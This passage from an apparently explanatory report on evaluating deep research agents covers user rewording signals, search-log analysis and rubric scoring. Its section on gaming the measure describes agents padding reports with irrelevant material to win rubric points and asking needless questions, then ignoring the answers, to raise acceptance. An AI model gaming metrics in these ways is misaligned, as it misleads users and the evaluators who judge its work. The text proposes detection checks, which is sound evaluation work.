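Rewording is probably the most informative, because the team can compare the two requests and see what the user added, as Wen and colleagues did. But the user may have left a new detail out of the first request or learned it from the report, and the text alone doesn't show which.

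*Agentic Search in the Wild*, by Ning and colleagues, analyzes logs of 14.44 million searches, grouped into 3.97 million sessions, from the second half of 2025. These logs are of limited use for studying such signals because agents, rather than users, wrote the queries. The logs also omit the user's request, the finished report, and any record of whether the answer was correct or the user was satisfied.

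Repeated searches in these logs are easy to misread. In 32% of steps from one query to the next, the agent searched for almost the same thing again. In fact-finding sessions, the share rose to 43% by the ninth step. These repeated searches returned mostly the same documents, with an average overlap of 78%. This could mean that the agent was stuck, but Ning and colleagues note that it could also have been checking a fact or following a restriction in its software. Even if it was stuck, it was having trouble finding evidence, which is different from misunderstanding its user. An agent can also misunderstand its user without repeating a search, as the manager's agent could by moving from one academic paper to the next.

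Ning and colleagues' labels could be more useful if a team applied them to users' requests. If a user types "deep research agents" and then "prices of commercial deep research agents", the second request narrows the first, which suggests a missing detail. Moving to another aspect of the topic more likely reflects a new interest, and nearly repeating the first request may mean that the run failed. Language models can probably apply these labels consistently, since two models gave the same label to 95% of the 2,000 pairs of agent queries that Ning and colleagues checked, but this doesn't show that either model could correctly identify why a user reworded a request.

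The rule for grouping queries into sessions would have to change. Ning and colleagues start a new session after a gap of ten minutes, which suits agents that usually search again within one minute. If a person waited 15 minutes for a report, read it for another 20 and then asked a follow-up question, the two requests would appear unrelated.

The team can check each signal against the reports that requesters have judged. Suppose users reworded their requests after 28 of the 66 reports that missed and 20 of the 134 that fitted:

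- **Precision:** 28 of the 48 rewordings followed a report that missed, or 58%, compared with 33% of all reports.
- **Recall:** rewordings followed 28 of the 66 reports that missed, or 42%.

In this example, a reworded request would be a good reason to look at a report more closely, but the number of rewordings would be a poor estimate of the failure rate because 38 failures led to no new request. Some of those users may have given up. Others may not have noticed the problem, such as a manager who picks a product without realizing the report left out data protection. A fall in rewordings could mean the reports have improved or their failures have become harder to notice.

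### How an agent could game the measure

An agent could raise its acceptance rate by covering every interpretation of a request. The manager might accept a 60-page report that includes a survey of academic methods and a history of search engines, because it also contains the product comparison they need.

Rubrics can also encourage irrelevant material. In *DRACO*, a report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all positive weights. Each task averages 35 criteria for desirable features and four for faults, so extra material can often earn points without losing any. Suppose a comparison of commercial products earns 60 of 80 possible points, or 75%. Adding a long section on academic methods earns six more points for defining terms, which raises the score to 66 / 80 = 82.5%. If the rubric also took off 10 points for irrelevant sections, the score would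 fall to 56 / 80 = 70%. Penalties in *DRACO* typically range from 10 to 25 points outside medicine, so one well-chosen criterion could remove the incentive to add such sections.

When requesters judge the reports, limiting their reading time serves the same purpose, as in the manager's form. The team can also ask them to mark the sections they used. If the manager used only three of the 60 pages, the report fitted their needs much less well than a yes-or-no decision suggests.

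An agent can also raise its scores by asking needless questions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions were more satisfied and accepted more faulty answers. An agent could therefore have fewer reports rejected just by asking questions, even if it ignored the replies.

To detect this, the team could add a group whose agent asks questions but then researches the original request without using the answers. Suppose 33% of reports miss when the agent doesn't ask, 29% when it ignores the answers and 21% when it uses them. Then being asked accounts for 4 of the 12 points of improvement, and the information accounts for the other 8. Some people may notice that the agent ignored their answers and reject the report for that reason, which would make the effect of being asked look smaller than it is. Participants should be told in advance that the agent may ignore their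 answers, and they should get a proper report afterward. An easier check is to have a colleague score the written criteria without knowing which agent asked questions.

Counting failures avoided per question discourages needless questions, but an agent can game that figure too. It could pack five decisions into one message, so the team should count each decision the user has to make. It could also ask only when the gap is obvious. An agent that asks one question and avoids one failure has a perfect ratio of 1.0, but 65 of its 200 reports still miss what the user wanted.
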